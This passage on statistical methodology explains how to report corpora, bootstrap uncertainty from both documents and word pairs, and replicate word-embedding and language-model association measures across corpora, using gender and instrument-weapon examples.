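Readers need to know the source, dates, genres and size of all three bodies of text, and what the researchers left out. If some of this information isn't available for a public embedding or language model, the researchers should say so.

The error bar should reflect uncertainty from both the documents and the word pairs. For a word embedding, each round of resampling draws documents with replacement, trains a new embedding, draws pairs with replacement, and computes the score. The standard deviation of the scores over many rounds includes both sources of error and the randomness of training. If this takes too much computation, researchers can estimate the two errors separately and combine them. In the earlier example, "nurse" had a standard error of 0.30 from the pairs. If resampling the documents gave 0.20, and the two errors were independent, the total would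 be √(0.30² + 0.20²), or 0.36. For a language model, researchers can resample the labelled texts and the scored texts instead, keeping all sentences from one document together.

Resampling doesn't show how the results would differ with another kind of text, so a study should also repeat the analysis on at least one other corpus. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries* used the same translated word lists on Wikipedia in 82 languages and on general web text in 75. Garg and colleagues supplemented their historical corpora with yearly embeddings of the *New York Times* from 1988 to 2005. For a language-model direction, the equivalent is to re-estimate the direction from labelled texts in another genre, or from labelled texts preceded by other text.

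A disagreement between corpora matters more for a general claim than for a claim about one corpus. The contrast between instruments and weapons had an effect size of 1.32 in the *New York Times* and 0.11 in Simple English Wikipedia. This difference refutes the claim that the association appears in any large body of English text, but not a claim about the newspaper alone.
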